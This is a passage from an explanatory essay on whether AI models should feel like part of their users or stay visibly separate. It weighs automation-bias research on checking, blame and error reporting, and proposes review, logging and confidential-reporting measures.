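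The opposing advice is to keep the AI visibly separate everywhere. Wheeler wants smart tools to stay noticeable, and Langham tells lawyers to treat AI drafts as a new clerk's work.

| | Making the AI feel like part of the user | Keeping the AI visibly separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | An error feels more costly, but people may stop doubting the source | People remember to doubt the source, but may leave the responsibility to the AI |
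| Blame | Excuses are harder to make, but people may accept blame for faults they could not have prevented | Hidden faults are easier to trace to the developer, but so are faults the user should have caught |
| Error reporting | People may tell the developer but feel embarrassed to tell colleagues | Reporting a fault is less embarrassing, but people may care less about getting it fixed |

Most entries in the table are inferences from experiments on related questions. Groom's suggestion is the harder of the two to defend, because it targets how operators feel about what they have done, while vigilance is needed beforehand. Kupfer and colleagues' notice made people feel more responsible but didn't reliably make them check more. Huang's participants blamed themselves for a bad apartment they had no part in choosing, only because the assistant was their partner. Strengthening self-extension could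 therefore make a soldier feel guilty about a sensor fault as well as about a reckless order.

Weakening people's sense that an AI is part of them also has risks. A rescue worker who feels detached from a search robot might suffer less after missing a survivor, but might also watch its video less closely. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that interfaces that diminish people's sense of moral agency can erode accountability.

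How designers separate the AI from the user probably matters a great deal. Giving an assistant a name and a face may help keep it at a distance, since Groom found that people extend themselves less into robots that look human. It may also weaken checking, because some of Wiles and colleagues' managers caught fewer errors when the AI was called a team member. A link to the source table separates the assistant's claims from the user's knowledge without suggesting that a colleague has already checked them. Aircraft makers have not settled on one answer to a similar question. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and finds that each philosophy has its own risks.

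The two approaches conflict less if people regard the report as their own but the assistant as separate from themselves. An employer can hold the consultant answerable for every figure while the software marks which figures the assistant supplied. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's successful experiment had roughly this arrangement, since the students had to answer for their accuracy and the aid's messages stayed in a separate corner of the screen. No experiment has tested the arrangement on people who already feel that an assistant is part of them.

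### Five proposals

Five practical measures follow from this research, but researchers have not tested any of them on people who feel that an AI is part of them.

| Measure | Tested or inferred? | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate the reviewer from the user | Inferred | Skitka's second crew member did not help, but worked beside the pilot |
| Hide authorship during review | Inferred | People saw more bias in decisions labeled as an algorithm's than in identical ones labeled as their own |
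| Log who did what | Inferred | People forget within about a week which ideas came from AI |
| Assign responsibility in line with control | Partly tested | Answering for accuracy reduced students' errors; nobody varied whether responsibility matched control |
| Offer a reporting route that does not reflect on the user | Inferred for AI | Aviation has such a route |

The case for a separate reviewer is that people are poor judges of their own biases. Mosier and colleagues cite advice from Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony that people outside a decision should review it, but consider this impractical in a cockpit, where there is no time to call anyone in. A market report can usually be delayed an hour for an outside review.

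Hiding authorship is meant to stop reviewers from going easy on their own work or on an assistant they use themselves. But it also removes useful information, because a reviewer who knows that the assistant read a figure from a scanned table knows where to look for errors. The software could hide who entered the figure and still show that it came from a scan.

A log would show that the assistant supplied the 13 percent and that the consultant never opened the table. This would correct mistaken memories, whether they favor the consultant or the assistant. But a log can't prove that anyone paid attention. A consultant who knows that the software counts clicks might open every table without reading any.

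The log should also help match responsibility to control. Managers may blame users who were right to trust a system, as in the dairy's control room. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) therefore suggests showing both groups how much the user and the system each contributed. The consultant would then bear little or no blame for a figure that the software altered after the final check.

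Aviation offers a model for error reports. *Lessons lost* describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database to which flight crews and air traffic controllers can report problems voluntarily, confidentially and without punishment. A similar system for AI errors could record which figure was wrong and what kind of source it came from, but not who failed to notice. That might suit people who feel that an assistant's mistake is their own. The consultant would still have to tell the client, who needs to know about the growth rate before ordering the stock.

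Logs and confidential reports can work against each other. If a manager can look up who approved the figure in an error report, the report isn't really confidential, and people who are embarrassed by the error will keep quiet. An employer could have a separate safety team receive the reports and let managers see the log only when a client has suffered a loss. Researchers could test fairly easily whether people would trust this arrangement by planting the same errors in documents at two offices, giving only one office the separate team, and comparing the share of noticed errors that people report at each.
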